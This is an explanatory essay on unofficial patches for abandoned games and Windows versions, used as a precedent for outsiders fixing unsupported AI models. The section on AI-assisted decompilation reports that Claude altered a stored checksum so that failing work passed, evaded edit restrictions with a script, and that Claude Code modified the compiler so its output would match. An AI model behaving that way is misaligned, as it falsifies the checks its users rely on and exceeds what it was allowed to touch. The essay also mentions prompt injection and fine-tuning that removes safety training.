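# Unofficial software patches as a precedent for outside safety fixes to unsupported AI systems

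## What do unofficial patches, model weights and the end of support mean?

An unofficial patch is a fix to a program that someone makes and distributes without the official maintainer's involvement. Players and outside programmers have written such patches for games, operating systems and hardware drivers, often after the company responsible had stopped supporting them or gone out of business. One of the longest-running is for *Vampire: The Masquerade – Bloodlines*, a role-playing game by the studio Troika Games. The publisher, Activision, set a firm deadline, and the game came out in November 2004 with many faults. Troika closed less than six months later, according to *A look back at Vampire*, a retrospective by the online game shop GOG.

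Werner Spahl, an analytical chemist at the University of Munich, was one of the players who got stuck. In Nexus Mods' interview *Ordering 32oz of Kobe Beef* (2025), he recalls that an unofficial patch already existed but did not help with his problem. He wrote to its maker, who told him how to get past the bug, said he was finished with the patch and gave Spahl permission to continue it. Spahl took over in 2005 and was still working on the patch as a hobby almost twenty years later, reading the players' forums for bug reports and fixing what he could. GOG includes a version of his patch with every copy of the game it sells.

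AI developers also stop supporting their products, and people keep using some of them. A language model that gives dangerous medical advice will keep giving it after support ends, for as long as someone has a copy to run. Could outsiders repair it, roughly as Spahl repaired *Bloodlines*?

AI researchers already use the word "patch" for safety fixes to models. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposed "safety policy patching" for models with known safety gaps. The patch is a short string of learned numbers that goes in front of the model's input, and for Meta's LLaMA-2 it adds 0.003% to the model's size. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also calls its method a safety patch and lists third-party auditors among its possible users. But Arif and colleagues wrote about the wait between major releases, and an abandoned model has no next release.

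### Patches, mods and cracks

People write programs as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. Customers usually buy a binary, the same program in the machine instructions a computer runs. Anyone with the binary can use the program, but finding out why it crashes may take reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product functions by examining it, without its design documents or source code.

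Source code can also get lost when a company closes. Looking Glass Studios, which made the 1999 game *System Shock 2*, shut down in 2000. In 2012 an anonymous fan known as Le Corbeau released an update that got the game running on modern machines. Techdirt's *Embrace Fans* reports that the fan probably worked from an incomplete copy of the source code leaked two years earlier. The company that later acquired the rights included the fan's patch in its re-release, and eventually found the real source code in the closet of one of the studio's founders.

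A patch, official or not, is data that changes an existing program or file, usually to correct a fault. Patches were once pieces of paper tape that suppliers sent to customers, who cut the faulty section out of the old tape and put the new one in its place. Today a tool commonly compares the old version of a file with the corrected one and records the differences, so the patch normally works only on that old version. Outsiders without the source code have modified whatever they could access, from configuration files to machine instructions. Any patch can break something that used to work, which programmers call a regression.

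Outsiders also make mods and cracks, which are easy to confuse with unofficial patches. A mod (short for modification) changes a product's intended use, for instance by turning a game into a different game. A crack removes copy protection. An unofficial patch generally does not change the intended use.

The line between a patch and a mod is blurry. Besides fixing bugs in *Bloodlines*, Spahl found unfinished material in the game's files and began restoring it, including a public library, several quests and an alternative ending. Some players were grateful and others wanted the game as Troika had shipped it, so he split the patch into a "basic" version that fixes bugs and a "plus" version that restores content. He told Nexus Mods that "what is a bug for somebody can be a feature for somebody else." Restoring content also took some invention. GameBanshee's *One Man's Endless Quest to Fix Vampire*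 describes how the game's composer, Rik Schaffer, gave Spahl unreleased tracks that belonged to no particular place in the game, so Spahl had to decide where to play them. Nobody can really say whether Troika would have made the same choices. A patcher who wants to restore what the developer intended often has to guess what that was. Someone patching an AI model could face the same problem, because its developer may have left only a general description of how the model should behave.

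People have had various reasons for writing unofficial patches:

- The company has closed, as Troika and Looking Glass did.
- A newer product has replaced the old one. Enthusiasts went on fixing Windows 98 years after Microsoft had brought out its successors, partly so that it would work with hard disks larger than 137 gigabytes.
- The official fix is coming, but too slowly. In January 2006 attackers could exploit a flaw in the way Windows handled a common image format. The security company ESET released an interim patch almost a week before Microsoft's scheduled one.
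- The developer sees no money in the work. Fans have translated many Japanese role-playing games that publishers never adapted for Western markets.
- The developer cannot cope with the number of faults. One release of the fan-made patch for the game *Gothic 3* contained more than 700 changes.

Several of these reasons amount to the end of support, the point after which a developer no longer issues fixes. Some developers announce a date years ahead, while others disappear. A program on the user's own computer still runs the day after support ends, with the same faults as before, but any further repair has to come from an outside maintainer such as Spahl. An outside maintainer is a person or body, other than the developer, that issues fixes for the product.

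### How developers make a language model

A language model is also a file that a computer runs, but nobody wrote its contents line by line. The developer first collects training data, a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and filters out some of the low-quality text. Then, in pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. When the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers that produced it. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are very good.

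Those numbers are the weights. Each one sets how strongly one simple computing unit in the network affects another, and together they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Even a fairly small language model has several billion of them. The training data and training code are roughly like source code, and the weights are roughly like the binary, because they are what runs and a person can learn very little by reading them directly.

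Pre-training alone produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Developers address this in a second phase, post-training, by training the model on example requests paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic signal rewards outputs that people or a checking program would rate highly. Safety training is part of this phase, and its examples and rewards push the model towards, for example, refusing to help build a weapon or answering a suicidal user with care. The results of safety training are stored in the same billions of numbers as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so there is no separate file that an outsider could open and correct.

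Pre-training uses far more data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models whose developers published their data, describes a pre-training mix of about 6 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens (23.7 terabytes) for pre-training the version with 7 billion weights, and 45 billion tokens (180 gigabytes) for post-training the whole family, which is less than one percent as much. Data volume is only a rough guide to difficulty, since good post-training examples take a lot of labour to produce. Still, this is probably the most encouraging number for anyone hoping to repair a model from outside. Volunteers are not going to repeat the pre-training of a leading model, which accounts for most of the hundreds of millions of dollars such systems cost, but a job closer in size to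 post-training, or much smaller, is more realistic.

The usual tool for that job is fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. In symbols, if θ stands for the full list of original weights, fine-tuning produces a new list

θ′ = θ + Δ

where Δ is the list of changes. Somebody who distributes only Δ is distributing something very close to a software patch. It is useless without the original model, and it fits only that model.

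A safety patch is a separately distributed change meant to make an existing model behave more safely. It can be an adapter, a small set of added numbers that changes the model's behaviour. A user can attach or remove an adapter without changing the original weights. The patch's builder also needs a standard of better behaviour to aim for. Arif and colleagues used a reference model, a safer model whose behaviour the patch is built to copy. The most common regression from such patches is over-refusal, in which the model starts refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer.

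Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training just as effectively as it can strengthen it. A fine-tune made to remove safety training is more like a software crack than a patch.

### Where the model runs

What an outsider can do depends first of all on who holds the weights.

A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model for their own use, but the weights stay with the provider. Hosting makes official repair easy, because the provider can correct the model once for every user. It also means the product includes more than the model. In ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI combines models with a chat interface, web access and filters. One common filter is a guard model, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones.

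An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, though the developer usually does not release the training data. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or make anyone install a corrected version. The download also does not include the filters around a hosted service, so whoever runs the model has to set up a guard model or run it without filtering.

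A few developers release much more than the weights. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, included the OLMo and Apertus models because their training data are known and the developers had published copies saved after each stage of post-training. An outsider can compare one of these models before and after a given stage and look up its training data. With most open-weight models, an outsider has the finished weights, perhaps the base model, and little information about the training in between.

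The third form is a device that depends on a hosted model. A talking toy, for example, contains a microphone, a loudspeaker and a small program that sends the child's words to a server and plays back the reply. The owner has bought the hardware and the compiled program, but the model that produces the replies runs on the server.

The end of support therefore means different things for hosted models and open weights. A developer that retires a hosted model often shuts it down at the same time, which leaves outsiders nothing to patch, and a device that relied on the model may become mostly useless that day. Open weights stay on people's disks with all their faults, so they are the closest case to *Bloodlines*.

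### Function, security and safe behaviour

"Fixing" an abandoned product can mean restoring its function, its security against attackers, or the safe behaviour of the model inside it. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

Function is whether the product does its job. Spahl's patch let players finish a game they could not finish before, and Le Corbeau's let them start one that no longer ran properly. The AI equivalents would be getting old weights to run on new chips, or connecting an unsupported toy to a new server. Users can judge these repairs well because they can see whether the product works.

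Security concerns whether an attacker can use a flaw to take over a computer or steal what is on it. The 2006 Windows flaw was a security flaw. AI products have such flaws too, because the software that loads a model and passes requests to it is ordinary code. An ordinary patch can fix that code without changing the weights. Users cannot see whether a security patch works, but a specialist can run the known attack against the patched program and confirm that the attack fails.

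Safe behaviour concerns what the model says and does while everything around it works as designed. If a chatbot describes methods of self-harm to a teenager, the fault is in its answers, even though it has not crashed and nobody has broken into it. People can ask an unlimited range of questions, so a patcher can test only a sample of requests, counting the harmful answers and needless refusals before and after the patch. The patcher cannot establish from any sample, however large, that the harmful answers are gone. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, so Spahl's remark about bugs and features applies more strongly here than it did to a vampire game.

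The incentives to install a patch differ too. A player who installs the *Bloodlines* patch gets a better game, but someone who installs a patch that stops a model from writing malware mostly protects other people, and may find that the model refuses a few more of their own requests.

Some problems fall into more than one category. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model with access to the user's files follows the instructions. This is partly a security problem, since an engineer can limit which files the model can reach. But the model's tendency to follow such instructions is a behaviour problem, and a patch for it needs the same kind of sampling as a patch for harmful answers.

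A repair meant to restore function can accidentally change behaviour. If hobbyists revive the talking toy by connecting it to a different hosted model, whether it is still suitable for a six-year-old depends on a model that the toy's maker never tested.

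## How did users repair games and operating systems without the source code?

Someone who has only the binary starts from a symptom, such as a crash. They usually reproduce the fault, watch the program in a debugger to find the instructions that cause it, change those instructions, test the result, and package the change so that other people can apply it to their own copies. Anyone can use a text editor to correct a wrong value in a configuration file, but fixing a mistake in the program's logic requires reading machine code.

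### A one-byte repair

Suppose an abandoned game keeps its weapons in a table with 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15, and crashes whenever the player opens a particular chest. The instructions below are real ones for ordinary PC processors.

The patcher first needs a way to cause the crash on demand, ideally a saved game from just before the chest. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a later change had fixed the bug or the crash just hadn't happened that time.

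Next the patcher runs the game under a debugger, which can pause the program at any instruction and show what is in memory and in the processor's registers (the few slots that hold the numbers it is working on). A disassembler translates the binary into assembly language, which has one short line per machine instruction. The original programmers' comments and variable names are gone, so the patcher sees "eax", the name of a register, where the source code probably had something like "weapon number".

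When the game crashes, the debugger stops at the instruction that failed. The actual mistake is often somewhere else. Here the game was trying to draw a weapon whose description was nonsense, because it had read entry 16 of the table. There is no entry 16, so it had picked up whatever came next in memory. A few instructions earlier, the patcher finds the check that should have prevented this:

```
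83 F8 10    cmp eax, 16    compare the weapon number with 16
7F 2A       jg  reject     if it is greater, jump to the error routine
```

The bytes on the left are in hexadecimal, where 10 means sixteen. The instruction `jg` means "jump if greater". The game rejects weapon number 17 because it is greater than 16, but wrongly accepts 16 itself.

"Jump if greater or equal", or `jge`, has the code 7D instead of 7F. Changing that one byte fixes the bug, so the game now rejects 16, and entries 0 to 15 work as before. The new instruction is exactly as long as the old one, which helps because machine code is full of distances, such as the 2A here, which means "42 bytes further on". Inserting even one extra byte would make many of them wrong.

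Another one-byte fix, changing 10 to 0F, has the same effect because it makes the game compare with 15. Neither fix deals with negative numbers. Both `jg` and `jge` treat the number as signed, so −1 counts as less than 16, and the game would read the memory just before the table. Changing the jump byte to 73 (`jae`, "jump if above or equal") makes the game treat the same bits as an unsigned number. −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295, so the game rejects it along with 16. This is probably the best of the three patches, unless another part of the game uses −1 to mean "no weapon", in which case it would cause a new bug.

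To test the patch, the patcher reloads the saved game and opens the chest. The patcher also checks that weapon 15 still works, because an overly strict comparison would reject that valid entry. The chest may now be empty. The patch has stopped the crash, but the patcher still doesn't know why the chest referred to a weapon that doesn't exist. The cause may be a separate mistake in the game's data.

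Finally, the patcher packages the change without including the game itself, which also matters legally. The patch can be a tiny program that stores a file name, a position in the file, the old byte and the new byte. If it finds 7F at that position, it writes 7D. If it finds anything else, the user has a different version of the game, and the patch stops without changing anything.

### When one byte is not enough

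Real repairs can look just as simple but be harder than they look. *Patch to Self* (Treiber, 2016) describes fixing a bug in the software of 0patch, a service from the Slovenian company ACROS Security that supplies small security fixes. A programmer had typed "equals" instead of "does not equal", so a check meant to keep invalid entries off a list was letting only invalid entries on.

Treiber planned to replace one jump instruction with its opposite. But the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, had simplified the code around the mistake. Only the invalid value could pass the faulty check, so the machine code wrote that fixed value into the list instead of the value it had checked. Reversing the jump alone would have put every valid entry on the list as an invalid one, so Treiber also had to replace the next few instructions. The finished patch had seven instructions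 and took an hour to analyse and write, for both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions. Treiber could read the source code, which made the programmer's intention obvious, but an outsider would have had to guess it from the machine code.

A longer correction often doesn't fit where the faulty code was. The patcher can then put the new code elsewhere in memory and overwrite the start of the old code with a jump to it, which programmers call hooking.

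Ilfak Guilfanov repaired Windows in memory in a similar way around New Year 2006. Windows Metafiles are images containing a list of drawing commands, which Windows passes to the library gdi32.dll. One command, SETABORTPROC, was meant to let people cancel a print job partway through, according to Computerwoche's *What you need to know about the WMF vulnerability*. Stephan Chenette traced the flaw through the disassembled library and found that a metafile could use this command to make Windows run code supplied by the image's creator. Attackers were doing this by 15 December 2005, and a victim only had to visit an infected website.

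Guilfanov was well placed to fix the flaw. *Ilfak to the rescue!*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, introduced him as the main author of IDA, a widely used disassembler. His fix was a small library that Windows loaded into every running program that used the common library user32.dll. There it changed the Escape function of gdi32.dll to refuse the dangerous command, SETABORTPROC. Pictures still displayed normally. In Hex-Rays' *Windows WMF Metafile Vulnerability HotFix*, he warned that some programs might use the command legitimately, asked people to tell him what the fix broke, and advised them to uninstall it once Microsoft's own patch was ready. He could not test every program on every Windows version. Later releases of the fix added support for versions of Windows 2000.

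Microsoft's patch removed support for the command in image files but still let applications register a cancel routine directly. In SANS Internet Storm Center's *Technical document on WMF vulnerability and Guilfanov's patch available*, an analyst who had annotated Guilfanov's code concluded that Microsoft had done the same thing as Guilfanov. But Microsoft could simply edit the source code and recompile the library.

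### Patching old versions of Windows for years

Guilfanov's fix dealt with one emergency. 0patch works in much the same way, but as a continuing service for Windows and Office versions that Microsoft no longer supports. The customer installs the 0patch Agent, a program that downloads the patches. According to 0patch's *What happens to the system after a micropatch is installed*, whenever a program loads a module (usually a DLL or EXE file), the agent applies all the patches for that module in memory before any of the module's code runs.

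Okta's *A Peek at 0patch* (2016) examined this process. Each patch contained the new code, its position, and the original bytes it would replace, as in the one-byte example. The agent put the new code in its own section of memory and overwrote the original bytes with a hook. Microsoft's files on disk don't change, so a customer can remove a bad patch immediately without restarting anything, but the old flaw returns if the agent stops patching.

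One of these patches is a single instruction long. In May 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Netlogon, a service on the Windows servers that handle logins for an organisation's network. An attacker on the network could crash such a server with one packet of data, and might have been able to run code on it. The faulty function used a maximum length in bytes as a number of characters, and because each character takes up two bytes, it could write twice as much as it should. 0patch's *Micropatches released for Windows Netlogon Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2026-41089)* (2026) compares the two repairs. Microsoft replaced the hand-written copying code with a safer call, cleared the memory beforehand and corrected the unit of length. 0patch used the instruction `mov edx, 0x40` (0x40 is 64) to halve the limit for the user name, the only value the attacker could control. Its staff then tested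 the patch by sending the malicious packet to a server, where it crashed the login process with the patch off and had no effect with the patch on.

0patch repaired this flaw on the older servers using an analysis by the company Aretiq AI, which had reverse-engineered Microsoft's official patch and worked out an attack from it. Several of 0patch's other patches from 2026 also began with a Microsoft update and a researcher's published account of the flaw. The outside maintainers of Windows 7 therefore depend partly on Microsoft's continuing work on newer versions. Someone patching a product whose developer has closed has no such updates to learn from.

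The work also grows with the number of versions, because 0patch writes each patch for one exact version of one module. For a flaw in Windows Explorer that Microsoft fixed in March 2026, it listed patches for 13 versions of Windows. Customers also need the right official updates installed, usually the last ones Microsoft issued, or the patch may not fit.

By the autumn of 2026, 0patch's coverage of products past their end of support included:

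- Windows 7, most versions of Windows 10 from 1803 onwards, and versions 21H2 and 22H2 of Windows 11. For the last version of Windows 10, which lost standard support in October 2025, it has promised at least five years of patches.
- Windows Server 2008 R2, 2012 and 2012 R2.
- Office 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2019, and Office 2021 from 13 October 2026. Kolšek (2026), in *Keeping Microsoft Office 2021 Secure For 3 More Years*, announced the last of these in August, pointing out that Microsoft would not be selling extended updates for Office as it had for Windows 10.

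0patch's enterprise plan costs €34.95 per computer per year before tax, according to WinFuture's *0patch startet "Micropatching" jetzt auch für Office 2021* (2026). It covers only security flaws, mainly critical ones, so ordinary bugs in Word remain unfixed. Benediktsson notes in *0Patch har oppdateringer for eldre Windows* (2026) that 0patch fixes most known security holes, but not all.

Changing programs in memory can also cause conflicts with antivirus software. One customer reported in the comments on a 0patch help page that PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, had stopped working on both Windows 10 and Windows 11. 0patch's staff had never seen this problem, but with the customer's help they traced it to a conflict with a protection feature in Avast's antivirus program and published a workaround.

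### Repairing a whole game

A security patch usually fixes one flaw, while a badly finished game may have hundreds. Many are outside the program code, because much of a game is data, such as maps, dialogue, the conditions for finishing a quest and the strength of a weapon. If the developer has released an editor for that data, fans can correct it fairly easily. Otherwise they have to write their own tools first.

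Testing a patch as large as the one for *Gothic 3*, with its 700-odd changes, is probably harder than finding each mistake. A change to one quest can break another that depends on it, and somebody has to play through the game to find out whether it did.

Le Corbeau probably used leaked source code to make the 2012 *System Shock 2* patch, though it looks like an extraordinary feat of binary patching. Techdirt reports that the patch, NewDark, first appeared on a French forum for fans of *Thief*, another series by the same studio. Le Corbeau kept improving it even after Nightdive Studios officially re-released the game and began making its own improvements. Nightdive's chief executive, Stephen Kick, expected the two efforts to "collide" eventually. This is a practical problem for any outside maintainer, because two people who change the same code separately can easily break each other's work.

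### Getting hold of the source code

With source code, a programmer can make the earlier one-byte repair by changing `>` to `>=` and recompiling. The compiler recalculates all the distances, so the correction can be any length. Programmers can also compile the game for a processor or operating system that did not exist when it came out, which a small patch to the binary cannot do.

Volunteers sometimes work from leaked source code. The code of *Falcon 4.0*, a combat flight simulator, leaked in 2000, and groups of volunteers used it to fix and extend the game for years. Kevin Klemmick, its lead software engineer, said in a 2011 interview that he wished he knew who had leaked it so that he could thank them. Leaked code can be incomplete, as with *System Shock 2*, and using it leaves volunteers in a doubtful legal position.

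Some companies voluntarily share the code. Ubisoft gave fans the source code of *Silent Hunter II* and *Destroyer Command*, two naval simulations whose joint multiplayer mode was too unstable to be of much use. The fans raised more than $7,000 to get started, and by 2003 volunteers had made the mode far more stable with a patch of five or six megabytes. This is the simplest arrangement for an outside maintainer, but it works only if the company still has the code and is willing to share it.

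If neither happens, programmers can rebuild the source code from the binary. One way is to write new software that does the same job. In October 2026, a developer known as LifeCoder demonstrated a reconstruction of *Battlefield 2*, a multiplayer shooter from 2005. GenerationAmiga's *Battlefield 2 gets an unofficial revival with Linux and macOS support planned* (2026) reports that a player's original copy of the game connected to the rebuilt server, which is good evidence that the two are compatible. Support for maps was still limited, and LifeCoder wanted to fix known security flaws before publishing the code. GenerationAmiga does not mention AI, so the project doesn't show what AI tools can do.

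A stricter method is matching decompilation. The programmer writes source code for one function (a small, self-contained piece of the program), compiles it, if possible with the compiler the game's developers used, and compares the result with the original. The programmer then revises the code until every byte matches. When every function matches, the new source code produces exactly the original game. The programmer can therefore check precisely whether the reconstruction is correct, but the work is very slow. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Paper Mario has been fully decompiled*, Ethan Roseman said the project to rebuild that Nintendo 64 game had taken more than three years.

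### How AI changed the cost of rebuilding

The main thing hobbyists put into reverse engineering is their own time. zpqrtbnk, who wrote *Reverse Engineering with Claude* (2026), remade the game *Rick Dangerous* about 25 years ago. People immediately asked for the sequel, but it never came because reverse engineering takes too long for someone with a full-time job and a family. Between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026, AI coding agents took over much of this work.

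Chris Lewis has documented the change in the most detail. In September 2024 Lewis began a matching decompilation of *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game from 1999. In late 2025 Lewis set up a script that gave Anthropic's model Claude one function after another, often running unattended for more than eight hours. Claude saved each function that matched and recorded the others as too difficult. Lewis reports in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that the project made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months.

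*The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* describes how the matched share of a game's code rose quickly from about 25% to 58%, then slowed. This is better evidence than a comparison with *Paper Mario* would be, because the game and the programmer stayed the same. But the pace was bound to drop, because the script always chose the function that looked easiest. Lewis, the programmer, got the share to about 75%, partly by first giving Claude functions that resembled ones already solved. In early January 2026, progress stalled with 157 functions left. Claude gave up almost immediately on functions of more than 1,000 instructions, and it did badly with graphics and mathematics. One function of only 86 instructions computed an inverse square root, and neither Lewis nor Claude could match it in months of trying.

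Lewis announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function had a match, a little under two years after the project began, having earlier thought progress might have stopped for good. OpenAI's Codex 5.5 seemed to do best on the last ten functions, although its predecessors had disappointed Lewis a few months earlier. Several volunteers also solved functions themselves, and Lewis wrote that the community "was more important than any model".

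The agents also cost money. An unattended run could use up the allowance of an expensive Claude subscription within days, so Lewis moved much of the routine work to GLM, a less capable but far cheaper open-weight model from z.ai.

Agents also sometimes cheated. Lewis's project verified the rebuilt game with a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file. Once, when Claude could not get a function to match, it changed the stored checksum instead. This made the test useless, but nobody noticed at first, and Lewis had to throw away all the work done after the change. Lewis then added code that blocked changes to the checksum, but Claude still got around some of the other restrictions, for instance by writing a script to edit a file it was not allowed to edit.

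A project to decompile *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, ran into similar behaviour. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did most of the decompiling and had helped rebuild 51% of the game's code, measured in bytes. When the agent got stuck, it altered the compiler so that the output would match. The project's founder at first thought this was justified, because the game was old enough that its developers might have used an earlier, unknown version of the compiler, but more experienced decompilers quickly dismissed the change. The agent also found a hidden minigame that nobody seems to have noticed in 25 years. By November 2026, the emulation newsletter Read Only Memo listed *Klonoa* among the games with at least 99% of their code rebuilt by programmers.

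People who mainly want to play an old game on a new machine can also use a shortcut called recompilation, which translates the binary one instruction at a time into source code that a modern compiler accepts. An instruction that adds 32 to a register becomes a line of code that adds 32 to a variable, and nobody has to know what the number is for. Lewis explains in *Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled* that work on the game's recompilation began when its full decompilation was only about 75% complete.

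But the translated game still has bugs, including some new ones. *Snowboard Kids 2* flickered so badly that parts of it were unplayable. The original game sent its graphics to the console in several batches per frame, which was harmless in 1999 but disrupted the modern software that adds extra frames for smoother motion. A more experienced programmer had to work out the cause. Lewis found that people can rarely fix a problem in a recompiled game unless somebody has already decompiled and understood that part.

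AI tools have made it much easier to produce such a port without that understanding. Read Only Memo's list includes dozens of ports that its author believes are largely machine-written, and experienced recompilation programmers warn that these will probably be impossible to maintain. A matching decompilation is a better starting point for repairs, but repairs still take work. Many functions in the finished *Snowboard Kids 2* code have only automatically generated names, so anyone who wants to fix a bug may first have to work out what those functions do.

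## Which unofficial patches earned trust, and why?

Most people who install an unofficial patch can't read machine code, so they have to take someone's word that it is safe. Most often they have relied on other users, and sometimes on an independent expert or the developer.

### Emergency patches for Windows

Ilfak Guilfanov's fix for the Windows Metafile flaw is the clearest case of experts vouching for a patch. The volunteers of the SANS Internet Storm Center, who track attacks on the internet, spent the New Year weekend of 2006 working on their own fix. One of them describes in the center's *Trustworthy Computing* how they realised that Guilfanov had already written essentially the same thing. They asked his permission to distribute it and worked with him to verify changes that let it run on more Windows systems. They reported that they had "very carefully scrutinized" the patch and that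 it did only what he claimed, could be reversed and was, in their opinion, safe and effective.

Many readers objected that no company would accept an unofficial patch. The volunteers replied that they had earned people's trust over five years and would now "expend some of that hard-earned trust". F-Secure also checked the code and installed the patch on all its own computers.

When Guilfanov released an update, the center reverse-engineered that too. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Updated version of Ilfak Guilfanov's patch / ,msi file*, the center published a checksum for the new file and signed it with its own cryptographic key. Anyone could then confirm that they had downloaded the file the center had reviewed, though a signature can't show that the review was right. The center had also posted a separate installer for the patch, but had to withdraw it because of problems with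 the file.

Computerwoche reported that Microsoft and some analysts, including Gartner, were advising administrators not to install the unofficial patch, pointing out that most major antivirus programs could now recognise the attack. The SANS volunteers disagreed, because a new version of the attack, published on 31 December, got past nearly all of those programs. The US government's computer emergency team took no side but linked to the patch. Microsoft had planned its official fix for 10 January 2006 but released it on 5 January. Schwartz (2006) pointed out in *WMF flaw provokes headaches, workarounds* that companies still needed time to test the fix and roll it out.

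Guilfanov's patch caused some trouble. One administrator installed it on seven machines, and Internet Explorer kept crashing on one of them until the patch was removed. Eckelberry (2006), in *We take a quick look at the Microsoft hotfix*, passed on an unconfirmed report of printing problems at a company, which is plausible, since the patch disabled a command meant for print jobs. But users could remove the patch through the normal Windows uninstall menu, as the blogger kurtsh (2006) explained. They could also leave it running while they installed Microsoft's update and remove it afterwards. SANS's advice seems to have held up well, since people needed the patch for less than a week and could remove it in a minute if it caused problems.

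Later that year a group of researchers tried to turn this kind of response into a standing service. The Zeroday Emergency Response Team (ZERT) went public on 22 September 2006 with a patch for a flaw in how Windows handled Vector Markup Language, a format for drawings on web pages. Attackers were already using the flaw to infect website visitors' computers. *Inside the Third-Party Patching Conundrum* (Naraine, 2006) names several well-known members, including the reverse engineer Halvar Flake, and quotes the group's representative Marcus Sachs, a former White House security expert, as saying the patch was not "created by some guy in a basement". According to *Technical Paper on the ZERT Patch and VML* (Evron, 2006), ZERT also published the source code of its patches, so other experts could check them.

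Many professionals still refused to use it, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the code. Susan Bradley, a partner at a Californian accounting firm, told Naraine that the firm couldn't risk losing Microsoft's support for its computers. Dave Goldsmith, the president of a security testing company, said a business would have "little recourse" if a third-party patch broke something or turned out to be malicious. In WeLiveSecurity's *Is ZERT right for you* (2006), ESET's liaison to ZERT wrote that the company did not support third-party patches, despite its own Metafile patch in January, and that only a few people should consider this one. ZERT's spokesman, Gadi Evron, called such patches a last resort.

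People still wanted unofficial patches. The security company eEye claimed that people downloaded its Internet Explorer patch more than 150,000 times in two weeks that March, many of them from corporate networks.

Microsoft released its official fix on 26 September, and ZERT withdrew its own. eEye's chief executive, Ross Brown, was sure that ZERT had forced Microsoft to break its monthly schedule. That is possible, but Microsoft had also released the Metafile fix early, months before ZERT appeared, and eEye had its own unofficial patches to promote.

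Naraine (2006) reported in *ZERT Patches Out-of-Support Windows OS* that ZERT then released versions of the patch for Windows 98, Windows Me and early releases of Windows 2000, for which Microsoft no longer offered free fixes. Bradley's worry about losing support hardly applies to a system that has none, and there was no free official patch to wait for. Jesper Johansson, a former Microsoft security consultant, objected for a different reason. He thought it "misguided" to expect one patch to prolong the life of a system designed for the threats of eight to ten years earlier, and said people should replace it. This seems right, though incomplete. An old system has many flaws, and fixing the one in the news may leave its owner feeling safer than they are.

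On 1 April 2007 ZERT released a patch for another Windows flaw, which eEye had already patched. In the mailing-list thread *More information on ZERT patch for ANI 0day* (2007), one reader asked who ZERT were, whether anyone had checked the patch and whether it was an April Fool's joke. Another replied that Microsoft's fix was already out. Gil Dabah, who wrote both ZERT patches, published his slides about them in *VML + ANI ZERT Patches* (2009), described as "an old presentation". The group seems to have become inactive between 2007 and 2009. A team of volunteers with excellent reputations could produce a good patch in an emergency, but the lasting service for old versions of Windows came from 0patch, which charges for it.

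### When the developer hands over the game

Epic Games released the multiplayer shooter *Unreal Tournament* in 1999 and eventually stopped working on it. In October 2019, a fan group called OldUnreal announced an agreement with Epic to take over maintenance of the game's code. In the announcement, copied to a forum by Rogaahl (2019, in *OldUnreal*), the group promised to fix bugs and keep the game running on modern machines, and said it would not "change the way the game looks or feels". Epic thanks the group on its page about the series (Epic Games, *Unreal Tournament*) and directs players to the group's downloads.

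A patch made under such an agreement is only partly unofficial, but Epic's role is small. OldUnreal states in its installation notes that Epic approved the project but has not "reviewed or tested" it. Volunteers do the checking, and the team thanks a long list of players, mod authors and server operators for it in the notes. One of them, Buggie, had sent in a record number of bug reports, and by 2025 was one of the main developers. The team keeps experimental versions separate from the releases it recommends to ordinary players, and makes sure that people with the new version can still play against those with the old one. There is no simple way to uninstall the patch, so the team strongly urges anyone who might want to go back to copy the whole game folder first.

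OldUnreal has interpreted its promise about looks and feel somewhat loosely. According to OldUnreal, the patches fix hundreds of problems but also add new graphics and sound drivers, more precise mouse control and menus that scale to modern screens. Much of this is hard to avoid when a game from 1999 has to run on a current computer. However, the team turns down requests for new features in the game itself.

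Epic later stopped selling its older Unreal games and turned off their online services (Epic Games, *Epic is turning off online services and servers for some older games*). In December 2025 OldUnreal took on *Unreal Tournament 2004*, again with Epic's approval. The team planned a free installer that would download the original disc, install the game and patch it (GamingOnLinux, *Unreal Tournament 2004 is getting revived by OldUnreal with approval*, 2025). The volunteers are unpaid and cover the costs of servers and software licences themselves. GamingOnLinux reported a public preview in February 2026 (*OldUnreal add new installers for Unreal Tournament 2004, Unreal Tournament GOTY*, 2026). In the release notes (OldUnreal, *UT2004 Patch 3374*), the team called it the game's first public patch in over 20 years and warned that "some new bugs may have slipped in".

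The team also had to deal with someone else's broken unofficial patch, which the operators of some older servers had chosen to install. The patch was preventing players with the new version from connecting to those servers, according to OldUnreal's announcement, which Unreal Mass Destruction's *Unreal Tournament 2004 is back!* reproduces in full. OldUnreal advised the operators to reinstall the last official version of the affected files.

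### Patches that went beyond repair

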